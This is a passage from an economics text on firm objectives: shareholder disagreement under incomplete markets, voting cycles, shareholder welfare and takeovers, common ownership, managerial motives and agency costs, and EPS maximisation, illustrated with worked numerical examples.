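| Before shares trade | No original owner would prefer the outcome of another plan, once prices have adjusted | No other plan, combined with payments, would benefit every original owner |
| After trading has closed | No final owner would gain from another plan that uses the same inputs | No other such plan, combined with payments, would benefit every final owner |

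If Ann and Ben still hold half each after trading, the current plan fails both tests in the bottom row, because Ann would gain from a switch and could afford to compensate Ben. The alternative passes if they can pay one another, because Ben would gain only 1.5 from switching back and Ann would want at least 6 to agree.

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed weighting shareholders' valuations by their final rather than initial shareholdings. A firm that manages to follow his rule always passes the test at the bottom right. Zierhut and Hara see this as only weak support for profit maximisation, because such a firm maximises a weighted sum of private opinions about plans that have no market price.

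Several conditions bring the owners back into agreement:

- **Spanning.** Investors can reproduce the payments from any plan open to the firm by combining assets that already trade. The contracts on the oil price would achieve this. Every plan then has a market price, and a firm that maximises profit passes both tests after trading.
- **A limited choice of plans.** If the firm can change only its scale, and every plan pays the same whether oil is expensive or cheap, Ann and Ben value each plan equally. Their disagreement is about proportions that the firm cannot alter.
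- **Similar attitudes to risk.** Suppose investors care only about the average and the variance of their income, can borrow and save safely, and can trade away the risks in their wages. If everyone also owns part of the firm from the start, profit maximisation can pass every test except the one at the top left.
- **Spanning and fixed prices.** The test at the top left is the hardest. The firm passes it if other assets can reproduce all its plans and its decisions leave market prices unchanged.

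The last condition is close to what Fisher assumed. Zierhut and Hara conclude that the more imperfect the market, the weaker the kind of agreement owners can reach.

Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hart and Zingales regard it as a minor problem, citing Hart's 1979 result about large economies. If Ann benefits from an unusual pattern of payments, so will many investors like her, and they will bid up the share price until the advantage has gone. Owners will then favour whichever plan has the highest market value. Zierhut and Hara reply that the proof needs many special assumptions. Hart also accepted that owners who all wanted the highest value might disagree about which plan would achieve it. Still, Hart and Zingales know of no case in which shareholders pressed a firm to provide a pattern of risk that they couldn't buy elsewhere. The problem undermines the general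 proof that owners agree, but it probably explains few real disputes.

Disputes over timing are easier to find, because owners who plan to sell care about the share price and owners who plan to stay care about what the share will pay. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, compare this to a country with a single carmaker that must paint all its cars either blue or pink. Blue cars would make the firm more valuable, but a shareholder who badly wanted a pink car might vote for pink. They show that spanning alone does not guarantee agreement if people expect to trade their shares later, as they learn more about the firm or reach retirement. If all the owners are about to sell, they agree because they all want the highest price.

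Grossman and Stiglitz also offer evidence that some firms do not maximise market value. A closed-end fund is a company that holds other companies' shares and whose own shares trade on the stock market. In the 1970s almost all such funds traded well below the market value of the shares they held. Their managers could have raised the funds' value by selling everything and paying the cash to shareholders, but did not. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that the funds' shareholders did not want the highest market value. That doesn't follow, because the managers would have lost their fees and so had their own reason to keep the funds going.

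### A defence that relies on changing owners

Sabarwal (2006), in *Value Maximization As An Ex-Post Consistent Firm Objective When Markets are Incomplete*, defends value maximisation by asking only whether the present shareholders would vote to replace the firm's plan for the present period. People trade shares anonymously, so today's owners don't know who will own the firm next year and cannot bind them. Managers can't credibly promise to follow today's owners' wishes next year, because next year's owners could remove those managers. Shareholders can therefore influence, at most, what the firm does while they own it.

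In Sabarwal's model, shareholders meet in every period after learning which events have occurred. Everything the firm buys or sells in that period has a known price. A group of owners could do better under another plan for the period, sharing the proceeds among themselves, only if they could afford more at current prices, so the other plan would have to be worth more. If the firm is already maximising value, no such plan exists. Sabarwal proves that no group of owners, whatever its size, would then vote for a change. The result also covers groups that own shares in different firms.

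Ann and Ben's case shows why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Once oil has turned out to be expensive, they both want more money. They could object to the firm's plan only if the firm could have earned more in that event without earning less in the other event. If the two plans are the only ones available, neither is open to that objection, so both pass Sabarwal's test. The theorem explains why owners who disagreed beforehand have no reason to rebel afterwards, but it does not help the manager choose between the plans.

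Sabarwal acknowledges that earlier disagreements remain unresolved. The argument also fails if shareholders can commit to keeping their shares, or if the owners are a few partners who know one another and run the business themselves. It best fits large listed companies, whose managers have little idea who the future owners will be.

### What a shareholder vote can settle

Voting does not necessarily avoid the need to know shareholders' private valuations. Suppose a farming company has three equal owners, Ann, Ben and Cara, and must choose crops for next summer. One plan pays 100 only if the summer is dry, another pays 100 only if it is mild, and a third pays 100 only if it is wet; otherwise, each pays nothing. The owners value the plans differently because they have different jobs and other investments.

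| | Dry-summer crop | Mild-summer crop | Wet-summer crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Value to Ben | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Value to Cara | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Ann and Cara would vote for the dry-summer crop over the mild-summer crop. Ann and Ben would vote for the mild-summer crop over the wet-summer crop, and Ben and Cara would vote for the wet-summer crop over the dry-summer crop. Each owner ranks the crops consistently, but majority voting produces a cycle, so whichever crop the firm chooses, two of the three owners would prefer another.

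Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If the owners first vote between dry and mild, dry wins and then loses to wet. If they start with mild and wet, mild wins and then loses to dry. Weighting the owners' valuations by their shares does not settle the choice either, since all three crops score 30. If the wet-summer crop paid 110 instead of 100, it would have the highest weighted score, but Ann and Ben would still vote for the mild-summer crop over the wet-summer one.

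Milne (1981), in *The firm's objective function as a collective choice problem*, argues that firms face this difficulty in general. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about ways of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow showed that no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are.
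- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Milne concludes that, under very general arrangements, no constitution for the firm can satisfy Arrow's conditions. The problem doesn't arise in Fisher's world, where all the owners rank the firm's plans in the same way. Owners can also settle the choice of a single quantity, such as the size of a dividend, if each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The middle owner's favourite then beats every other amount in a majority vote. This result doesn't cover most business plans, which differ in more than one respect.

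*Majority Choice and the Objective Function of the Firm Under Uncertainty* gives a more hopeful result. It proves that, in one model of incomplete markets, there is always a production plan that a majority of the firm's initial shareholders approve. This is compatible with Arrow's theorem, which rules out a method that works for every possible set of preferences, because a particular model can restrict what people prefer. Majority approval is much weaker than agreement, since the remaining shareholders may lose.

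Many real companies violate Arrow's condition against a dictator. Someone who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can give a company a consistent objective, but it need not be market value. Shareholders in widely held companies rarely vote on business plans, so we shouldn't expect these companies to switch repeatedly between the same plans. The voting cycle matters because it shows that a manager who wants to do what most owners prefer may have no best plan to choose, even if the manager knows every owner's preferences.

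### Owners who would give up profit

The shareholders discussed so far want only money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider shareholders who also care about harm to other people. They define shareholder welfare as how well off shareholders are in their own judgment, and point out that people who pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken might want the companies they own to make similar choices.

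In their model a company chooses between a clean plan with profit *C* and a dirty plan with profit *D*, which does damage *H* to people outside the firm. An owner holds a fraction *α* of the shares and gives the interests of society a weight *λ* between 0 and 1. When making a decision for which they feel responsible, the owner puts a weight of 1 − *λ* on their own share of profit and *λ* on the same share of profit minus damage. The dirty plan is then worth

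*α*(1 − *λ*)*D* + *αλ*(*D* − *H*) = *α*(*D* − *λH*),

and the clean plan, which does no damage, is worth *αC*. The owner chooses the clean plan if *C* is greater than *D* − *λH*, which rearranges to

*λ* > (*D* − *C*)/*H*.

An owner prefers the clean plan if their social weight exceeds the profit lost divided by the damage avoided. If the dirty plan earns 100 and does damage of 20, and the clean plan earns 90 and does none, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. An owner with a weight of 0.6 values the dirty plan at 100 − 12, or 88, and prefers the clean one, while an owner with a weight of 0.4 values it at 92 and prefers the dirty one. If owners with weights above 0.5 hold more than half of the votes, the clean plan wins, although it lowers the company's market value from 100 to 90.

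This condition does not depend on the size of the shareholding because Hart and Zingales assume that owners feel responsible only for their own share of the damage. Their later article assumes instead that owners consider the whole effect on everyone else. Its example is whether the retailer Costco should stop selling chickens raised with antibiotics, at an illustrative cost of 120 and a benefit to public health of 180. Under the earlier formula, an owner would need a social weight above 0.67 to favour stopping. Under the later one, someone with a third of the shares needs a weight above 0.4, and someone with 1% needs only about 0.02, because a small shareholder bears little of the cost and can do a lot of good by voting. Whether ordinary investors would give up profit thus depends heavily on how they think about responsibility, which the theory cannot determine.

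Hart and Zingales accept that Milton Friedman's reply, that shareholders can do good with their own money, works for charity. If the clean plan just meant giving 10 to a charity that did 10 worth of good, the threshold would be 10/10, and no owner's weight can exceed 1, so every shareholder would rather receive the cash. Friedman's conclusion holds here because the good deed is separable from the business, so an individual can do it as cheaply as the company can.

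Much corporate harm is not separable in this way. In the example, the company can prevent 20 of damage by giving up 10 of profit, but cleaning up afterwards might cost shareholders far more than the extra 10 they received. Hart and Zingales give the case of DuPont, a chemical company whose shareholders could not easily collect its plastic waste. They could try to pay the company to produce less, but each would prefer that the others paid. If DuPont itself reduces the waste, all its shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings.

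Friedman would also leave such harms to governments. A tax of 20 on the damage would cut the dirty plan's profit to 80, so even purely selfish owners would choose the clean plan. Hart and Zingales agree that value maximisation works when governments tax harm correctly, but they doubt that governments do so, particularly for climate change, which requires many governments to act together. They also reject the idea that maximising profit is neutral between shareholders, because either plan leaves some owners worse off, whether they want more money or object to the dirty plan.

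Hart and Zingales show that competition can make clean choices more common. Suppose competition has pushed prices so low that the dirty plan earns only 6 and the clean plan would lose money. The clean choice is then to close down, so the owners give up only 6 to avoid damage of 20, and the threshold falls to 0.3. However, they may hesitate if a rival would take over their customers and pollute just as much.

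### How a takeover can defeat the owners' wishes

Suppose every owner has a social weight of 0.9 and the company has chosen the clean plan, so its market value is 90. A bidder who cares only about money offers 95 for all the shares and will buy any that owners sell, even if too few accept to give the bidder control. If the bid succeeds, the remaining owners will have to sell at 92. Each owner is too small to affect the outcome and gains by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, selling now brings 95 rather than 92. If it fails, an owner who sold at 95 can buy the shares back for 90.

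All the owners therefore sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty plan and makes a profit of at least 5. The same owners would have rejected that plan in a vote. Hart and Zingales explain the difference by assuming that people feel responsible only for outcomes that their own choice might decide. Voters know that their own vote matters only if it breaks a tie, and they vote as though it will. A small shareholder who sells to a bidder can be almost sure that the bid would have had the same result without that sale.

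No comparable force works in the other direction. Someone who bought a dirty company for 100 and cleaned it up would own a company worth 90. Hart and Zingales assume that people take no lasting pleasure in damage they have prevented, so this buyer is left only with a loss of 10. They call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". They cite an experiment as evidence that people avoid moral choices when they can. In it, between 10% and 25% of households stopped answering the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call.

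The result depends on this view of morality. If owners instead followed Immanuel Kant and asked what would happen if everybody sold, they would accept an extra 5 only if their social weight was below 5/20 (0.25), and the bid in the example would fail. The result also depends on takeover rules. Delaware law now makes it hard to threaten the remaining owners with a much lower price, and because of poison pills, a hostile bidder usually has to win a shareholder vote first. Activist investors need other shareholders' votes too. Hart and Zingales accept that the drift is probably weaker than it once was, but think it survives because boards and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximise financial value.

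Hart and Zingales's remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy, as some already do. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal that the company disclose how much plastic it releases, and 64% of Exxon Mobil's backed one on whether its lobbying was consistent with international climate goals. Hart and Zingales take such votes as a sign that investors want more than money. But the votes are weak evidence that investors would accept much lower profits, because disclosure costs a company little and may also help investors judge financial risks.

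Fox and Patel (2024), in *Shareholder Preferences and Corporate Behavior*, agree that investors differ but doubt that votes will change much. In widely held American companies, the only relevant binding votes are those that elect directors, so investors' wishes reach managers indirectly. Fox and Patel also worry that managers could use a broader objective as cover for serving themselves. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences vary enough, the problems of collective choice might make market value the best workable objective.

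### Owners who also hold the rivals

Diversified shareholders can disagree with other owners about what a firm should do, even if they all care only about their own wealth. Suppose an index fund owns 10% of each of two competing airlines, Alpha and Beta, while Alpha's founder owns 10% of Alpha and nothing else. A fare cut by Alpha would raise its profit by 10 and reduce Beta's by 30. The founder would gain 1. The fund would gain 1 on Alpha but lose 3 on Beta, so it would prefer Alpha not to cut fares.

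Economists describe a firm that takes account of such owners as maximising

own profit + *κ*₁ × (first rival's profit) + *κ*₂ × (second rival's profit) + …,

where each weight *κ* reflects how much of that rival the firm's owners hold, relative to their holdings in the firm itself. If Alpha's managers listen equally to the founder and the fund, an extra 1 of profit at Alpha gives these two owners 0.2 between them, and an extra 1 at Beta gives them 0.1. The weight on Beta's profit is therefore 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The fare cut scores 10 − 0.5 × 30, or −5, and Alpha's managers reject it. A weight of 0 gives ordinary profit maximisation. With a weight of 1, Alpha would set its fares as if it and Beta were a single company.

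If all the shareholders held the same portfolio, they would agree on an objective, but it would be the value of the whole portfolio rather than of any one firm. The plaintiff in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* wanted something similar. A firm's value and the portfolio's value can conflict. Stout (2013), in *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever. The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value*, argues that the oil company BP kept its share price high for years by saving money on safety. Investors who owned only BP gained, especially if they sold before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Diversified investors had more to lose, because the spill also hurt BP's bonds, other oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico, and the region's tourism and fishing.

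These weights could be large. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated them for large American companies from shareholder records. The average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017, mainly because more investors held diversified portfolios. These are the weights managers would use if they served their shareholders' portfolios, but the evidence that they do so is much less clear.

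The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on American routes according to how far the competing airlines had the same shareholders. They estimated, as Hart and Zingales report, that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%. The measure of common ownership on a route combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers. In 2022, Dennis and colleagues found that the passenger shares, rather than ownership, produced the link with fares. This is a serious objection, because an airline's share of a route can change along with its fares for reasons unrelated to shareholders.

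Studies of banks also disagree. Azar and colleagues found that common ownership had effects comparable to those for airlines, while Gramlich and Grundl found fairly small effects on the prices and quantities of deposits.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson tried a more direct test in a 2021 working paper on breakfast cereals. They estimated how shoppers respond to prices, then calculated what each cereal would have to cost to make under two assumptions: that its producer maximised only its own profit, and that it also gave weight to its rivals' profits. They then checked which set of implied costs behaved as real costs should. The data fitted own-profit maximisation better. The study avoids the problem with the airline measure, but it covers one industry and depends on their model of how shoppers choose.

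Researchers have more recently looked for ways common ownership could affect managers without anyone telling them to compete less. Miguel Antón and colleagues reported in 2023 that executives' wealth depends less on their own firm's performance when its shareholders also own more of its competitors. Such executives have less reason to compete hard for customers, even if they never think about who owns the rivals. The finding makes the theory more plausible, but incentives could also be weaker because index funds supervise companies loosely. The evidence so far does not justify the general claim that firms maximise the value of their shareholders' portfolios, although common ownership may weaken competition in some industries.

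### Owners whom managers do not know

A manager who wanted to combine all these wishes would first have to find out what they were. This is easy enough in a family firm, but a large listed company's owners change every day, and its share register may name only the funds that invest their savings. Even a perfect survey would soon be out of date. A factory can last for decades, and the survey would miss many of the people who will own the company during that time because they have not yet bought their shares.

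The share price, by contrast, is always available, and every owner has some interest in it because it determines what they would get if they sold. It matters most to owners about to sell, and managers can't tell who they are. Price therefore becomes the default signal. Sabarwal's argument about changing owners supports the same conclusion.

If managers rely on price because they don't know their shareholders, firms with a few known owners should behave differently. Hart and Zingales cite two studies that fit this prediction. One found that privately held wine producers served the tastes of their main owners rather than maximising profit, and the other found that privately held companies did more than listed ones to curb pollution. But private companies differ from listed ones in other ways, such as how they raise money, so shareholder anonymity may not fully explain the difference in behaviour.

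Stout objects that following the share price by default is not neutral between owners. Managers who do so serve an imaginary "Platonic" shareholder who cares only about one company's price at one moment. Stout argues that in practice this favours the most short-sighted, undiversified and selfish investors. Stout would rather let managers satisfice, which means choosing a plan that does well enough by each group of owners without searching for the best one. Managers would then not have to rank the owners, but someone would still have to decide what counts as well enough.

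Hart and Zingales think managers could ask shareholders what they want, since an online poll costs little. They also suggest funds that promise to vote in a particular way on issues such as the sale of assault weapons. Some funds have begun to pass votes on to their investors. According to Fox and Patel, the asset manager BlackRock extended this option in 2024 to about three million American accounts invested in one of its index funds. Investors choose from six broad policies, including one based on Catholic teaching and one focused on climate. Their choices give managers some information about what investors want, but not about how much profit an investor would give up to avoid a particular harm.

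Managers can also know something about their shareholders without knowing their names. The board of a large American company can be fairly sure that diversified investors own most of its shares, and it can learn from shareholder votes that many of them care about pollution. Anonymity is therefore a better reason not to tailor decisions to particular owners than to assume that all owners care only about the share price.

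Managers also cannot use the share price to discover the wishes that the default ignores. In Hart and Zingales's model, people who would vote for the clean plan will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if they had no part in its decision. The dirty company is worth 100 and the clean one 90, whether the owners have social weights of 0 or 0.9. A manager who watched only the share price would choose the dirty plan in both cases, without learning whether the owners would have voted against it.

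## The view that managers serve their own interests and the measures they are judged by

Owners whom managers do not know are also badly placed to supervise them. Suppose an investigation of a company's managers would cost 50,000 and raise the company's value by 1 million. Someone with 10% of the shares would gain 100,000, so it would be in their interest to pay for it. If a thousand people each hold 0.1%, each would gain only 1,000, so none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 950,000 after the cost. They could split the bill, but each does best if the others pay it.

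### Owners without control

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, found large companies in roughly this position. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, a provident and loan association for its employees, held 0.34% of the shares. The twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%. Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies, and that these manager-controlled companies held 58% of the combined wealth of the 200. The figures are approximate, because reasonably reliable information existed for only about two-thirds of the companies, and Means relied on press reports and "street knowledge" for many of the rest.

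Votes gave small shareholders little power. Those who did not attend the annual meeting could abstain or sign a proxy, a form that passed their vote to a committee the managers had chosen. Managers could therefore in effect appoint their own successors. Even a large shareholder could struggle to remove them. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, had to campaign among the other shareholders to remove its chairman, and won with 59% of all the votes. Means doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have done it. Those in control could also charge the company for the cost of defending themselves.

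In *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle imagine someone who controls a company, owns 60% of it and makes $1 million by selling it property. This person loses $600,000 as a shareholder but still gains $400,000 overall, at the other shareholders' expense. With 1% of the shares, they would gain $990,000.

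Berle and Means also mention less crude motives. Managers might reinvest profits to enlarge their own power, or take such pride in their work that they make better products than would suit the shareholders. They might also want a reputation for success, which would give them the same goal as the owners if people measure success by profit. Berle and Means do not try to establish which motive is most common.

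Ma and Shleifer (2025) point out in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that the remedy depends on the manager's motive. A manager who spends $1 of the company's money on a needless expansion may get only a few cents' worth of satisfaction, so even a modest shareholding can deter them. A manager who pockets the $1 gains all of it, and it takes the law to stop that. Ma and Shleifer report that in countries where the law protects investors poorly, self-dealing by controlling shareholders is the main problem, and scattered ownership cannot last because small shareholders keep losing their money. The widely held American company, whose managers are more likely to serve shareholders poorly than to steal from them, thus depends on fairly effective laws against theft.

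### Sales and growth as objectives

In the 1950s and 1960s several economists accepted that managers had goals of their own but still modelled the firm as maximising something. The American economist William Baumol proposed that large firms with few competitors maximise their sales revenue, as long as profit does not fall below some minimum. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, quotes two kinds of reason for this. One is that falling sales drive away customers, retailers and lenders and weaken the firm's hold on its market. The other is that managers' pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on the firm's size than on its profit.

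Suppose a toy maker spends 40 on making each toy and has no other costs.

| Price | Toys sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 |

A manager maximising profit charges 70. A manager maximising revenue who must deliver a profit of at least 800 charges 60. If the rent goes up by 100, profit falls by 100 at every price. The first manager still charges 70, because that is still the most profitable price. The second would make a profit of only 700 at 60, and so has to raise the price to 70. Baumol used this reasoning to explain why large firms pass higher overheads on to customers, which is puzzling if they were already charging the most profitable price.

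A prediction like this is valuable because most of what a sales maximiser does could also be a way of maximising long-term profit. A low price might cost the toy maker 100 this year but win customers who bring in more than that later.

Baumol arrived at the minimum-profit condition after a private exchange with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Baumol's first draft assumed that firms pursued sales when setting prices and profit when choosing investments. Galbraith replied in January 1958 that this was an "altogether too flexible" use of assumptions. Chirat reports that Baumol conceded within days that sales and profit could not each matter more than the other, and proposed instead that firms maximise sales subject to a minimum profit. Galbraith's complaint applies to any theory that lets the firm's objective change with the decision being explained.

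Marris (1963), in *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise*, made growth the objective. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *Modern Microeconomics*, describes the aim as balanced growth, in which demand for the firm's products and its supply of capital expand at the same rate. Managers are limited by the skills of their own team and their wish to keep their jobs. To grow faster, they must keep profits they could have paid to shareholders and invest them in less and less promising projects. Past a certain point, this lowers the share price and makes a takeover more likely. If the firm would be worth 1,000 at 4% growth, 950 at 6% and 850 at 8%, and a bid would cost the bidder about 100, managers can safely choose 6% growth but not 8%.

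The firms in Baumol's and Marris's models still each maximise a single quantity, but not one the shareholders asked for. The shareholders' interests only limit how far managers can pursue it.

How much value managers would sacrifice to make their company bigger depends on their own stake in it. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive who owns 5% of a company worth $1 billion and is tempted by a $100 million investment that will pay back nothing. The investment would cost the chief executive $5 million, which is a tenth of their wealth if all of it is in the company's shares. Ma and Shleifer find it implausible that prestige could be worth so much. They cite a study of Swedish firms in which the average chief executive held 45% of their wealth in the company they ran. The argument is weaker for a manager with 0.1% of the shares, who would lose only $100,000.

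### Who pays for a manager's perks

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out how a manager's behaviour changes with the size of their stake. Suppose a founder owns the whole of a company that would be worth 10,000 without a private plane. A plane would cost the company 1,000 and give the founder enjoyment worth 300. As sole owner, the founder bears the full 1,000 and does without. If the founder sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, the plane costs them only a tenth of the price, or 100, and they buy it. In general, a manager who owns a fraction *α* of the shares will take a perk that costs the company *c* and is worth *b* to them if

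*b* > *αc*.

Here the founder buys the plane if their stake is below 30%.

Jensen and Meckling show that the founder pays for the plane if the new shareholders anticipate the purchase. The shareholders expect the company to be worth 9,000 afterwards, so they pay 8,100 for their 90%. The founder ends up with 8,100 in cash, shares worth 900 and a plane they value at 300. The total is 9,300, which is 700 less than the founder had as sole owner.

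The founder therefore has a reason to accept supervision. If an independent auditor could prevent the purchase at a cost of 200, the company would be worth 9,800 and the founder would be 500 better off than with the plane. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three things:

- what the principal (here, the outside shareholders) spends on monitoring the agent
- what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, which they call bonding
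- the residual loss, meaning what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal.

Eliminating the residual loss is seldom worthwhile. If the auditor cost 800, the founder would be better off selling the shares at the lower price, provided they had a good enough use for the cash. The company would not be maximising its value, but no other arrangement would make both sides better off. Jensen and Meckling conclude that a manager's failure to maximise value is "perfectly consistent with efficiency".

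The argument that the founder pays for waste assumes that buyers of the shares foresee it. In a company whose founder sold out decades ago, the loss from any waste that investors did not expect falls on whoever holds the shares when it comes to light. Jensen and Meckling suggest that the most important conflict is probably over effort rather than perks, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures and may avoid them as too much trouble. This is also harder for an auditor to detect, because the accounts show spending on perks such as a company plane but not the products that managers never tried to develop.

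### The firm is not an individual

Jensen and Meckling assume that every person in their model maximises something, but they warn against saying the same of the firm. They call it "seriously misleading" to ask what the firm's objective function should be, because the question treats the firm as a person. In their account, a firm behaves like a market. The price of wheat results from what many buyers and sellers want, and a firm's decisions likewise result from bargains between people with conflicting aims.

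The conflict also exists below the chief executive. Jensen and Meckling note that chief executives cannot perfectly control their vice-presidents, who can divert some of the company's resources to their own ends. Even if a chief executive wanted to maximise value, the company would therefore fall short of doing so.

In *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, Hill (2024) objects that Jensen and Meckling call organisations "simply" legal fictions, and that later writers moved from "legal fiction", meaning artificial but real, to "fictitious", meaning nonexistent. Hill argues that this leaves little room for holding an organisation itself responsible, and that a theory centred on managers who cheat shareholders neglects corporate power and harm to outsiders. These are good reasons to treat the corporation as a unit when assigning blame, but they do not show that it has a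 goal of its own. A court can convict a company of dumping waste without finding that the company, or anyone in it, was maximising anything.

### How a measure becomes the objective

The natural remedy for a manager's small stake is to pay for results. Suppose a manager receives 10% of each year's profit as a bonus. They will now refuse an office refurbishment that costs the firm 1,000 and is worth 50 to them, because it would cut their bonus by 100. But the research project from the first section lowers this year's profit by 100, so it would cut their bonus by 10. If they expect to leave before the project pays off, they will reject it, even though it would raise the firm's value.

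Owners cannot tell whether each decision was right, so they tie managers' pay to something they can observe. Managers then have a reason to improve that measure in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the way the owners intended. Paying in shares has the same weakness if the share price can depart from fundamental value. Ma and Shleifer recount that the internet bubble of the late 1990s led Jensen to reconsider his long-held belief that markets price shares correctly. Jensen had seen pay in shares as essential to good governance, but concluded that when shares are overpriced it can lead managers to destroy value by making bad acquisitions and manipulating earnings to keep the price up.

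For listed companies, the most closely watched measure is probably EPS. Analysts forecast it, executives tell survey researchers that outsiders judge them by it, and as Park argued, managers come under pressure to meet the forecasts. Ben-David and Chinco (2026), in *The max EPS Paradigm for Corporate Finance*, ask what a rational manager would do if next year's expected EPS were the only thing they cared about:

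expected EPS = (operating income − interest paid on debt + interest earned on cash) / number of shares.

Such a manager compares sources of money by their cost in next year's profit. Borrowing costs the interest rate, and spare cash costs the interest rate it would have earned. New shares cost the earnings yield, which is expected EPS divided by the share price, because the new shareholders will claim part of the profit. The manager accepts a project if next year's income from it, divided by the amount invested, exceeds the lowest of these three rates.

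A hypothetical company has 100 shares priced at 25 each and an expected profit of 100, so its EPS is 1 and its earnings yield is 4%. A project costs 100 and will earn 4.5 a year forever. The company can borrow at 5%, and its spare cash earns 3%. Shareholders require a return of 10%, so the project is worth 4.5/0.10, or 45, and its NPV is −55.

| | Expected profit | Shares | EPS | Fundamental value per share |
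|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 100 | 100 | 1.000 | 25.00 |
| Project, paid for with four new shares | 104.5 | 104 | 1.005 | 24.47 |
| Project, paid for by borrowing | 99.5 | 100 | 0.995 | 24.45 |
| Project, paid for with spare cash | 101.5 | 100 | 1.015 | 24.45 |

The project makes the original shareholders poorer in every case. A manager who maximises earnings per share would still accept it if the company had spare cash or could issue shares, and would reject it only if the company had to borrow.

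New shares appear to cost the company only 4%, although shareholders require 10%, because the 4% counts only next year's profit. If the company pays out all its profit and investors expect the payments to grow by 6% a year, a share that earns a profit of 1 next year is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or 25. The buyers of the four new shares receive part of that growth, while the project's income stays at 4.5. EPS is therefore higher with the project for three years and lower in every later year, but a manager who looks one year ahead sees only the increase.

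In an earlier paper, *Modeling Managers As EPS Maximizers* (Ben-David and Chinco, 2024), the same economists prove that an EPS maximiser's investments can differ from an NPV maximiser's for four reasons. The EPS maximiser does not adjust for risk, and it ignores income beyond next year, financing costs beyond next year, and the value of the shareholders' option to default on the company's debts. Critics usually accuse companies that chase EPS of investing too little, as happens with the research project, but the project in the table shows that they can also invest too much.

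### What the EPS model explains

The model makes the most predictions about how companies raise and return money. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that in a market without taxes, bankruptcy costs or similar complications, a company's value does not depend on how much it borrows. Debt is cheaper than shares, but it makes the remaining shares riskier, and the two effects cancel out. A manager maximising NPV in such a market has no reason to prefer one level of debt to another.

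An EPS maximiser does have a reason, because EPS does not account for the added risk. Ben-David and Chinco give the example of a manager who needs $10 billion to buy assets that will earn $400 million a year and can sell shares at $50 each.

| Amount borrowed | Interest | Profit | Shares issued | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $400 million | 200 million | $2.00 |
| $3 billion | $90 million | $310 million | 140 million | $2.21 |
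| $6 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 80 million | $2.50 |
| $7 billion | $255 million | $145 million | 60 million | $2.42 |

Lenders charge more as the debt grows. At $6 billion of debt, borrowing another dollar would cost 5%, which equals the earnings yield of $2.50/$50, so the manager stops borrowing there.

If a company's earnings yield is below the interest rate on safe debt, even the first dollar of borrowing lowers its EPS. The model therefore predicts that behaviour changes sharply where the two are equal. Companies with a lower earnings yield, whose shares are expensive relative to their profits, should avoid debt, pay for things with new shares and let cash pile up. Companies with a higher yield should borrow and buy back shares. Ben-David and Chinco compared the two groups using company data from 1976 to 2023.

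| | Earnings yield below the safe rate | Earnings yield above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities as a share of assets | 46.6% | 56.9% |
| Chance of buying back at least 1% of shares in the next year | 26.9% | 45.4% |
| Growth in cash over the next year, as a share of assets | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Acquirers that paid mainly in shares | 40.1% | 16.8% |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but they could have other explanations. For example, a manager who thinks the company's shares are overpriced would also pay for acquisitions with shares. The location of the break is better evidence. Ben-David and Chinco found it where the earnings yield equals the safe interest rate, whatever that rate was at the time, and companies that crossed it from one year to the next changed their behaviour. The break falls at a share price of 33 times earnings when the safe rate is 3%, and at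 about 14 times when the rate is 7%. Theories about overpriced shares or risky growth companies don't obviously explain why the break would move with the safe rate.

The same table is evidence against the idea that companies maximise only EPS. If they did, companies below the line would have no debt and never buy back shares. Yet their liabilities average almost half of their assets (though not all liabilities are borrowing), and more than a quarter of them buy back shares in a given year. Ben-David and Chinco suggest that managers first check whether a policy would raise EPS and then adjust for other considerations. They leave open whether EPS explains 60% of corporate decisions or 95%.

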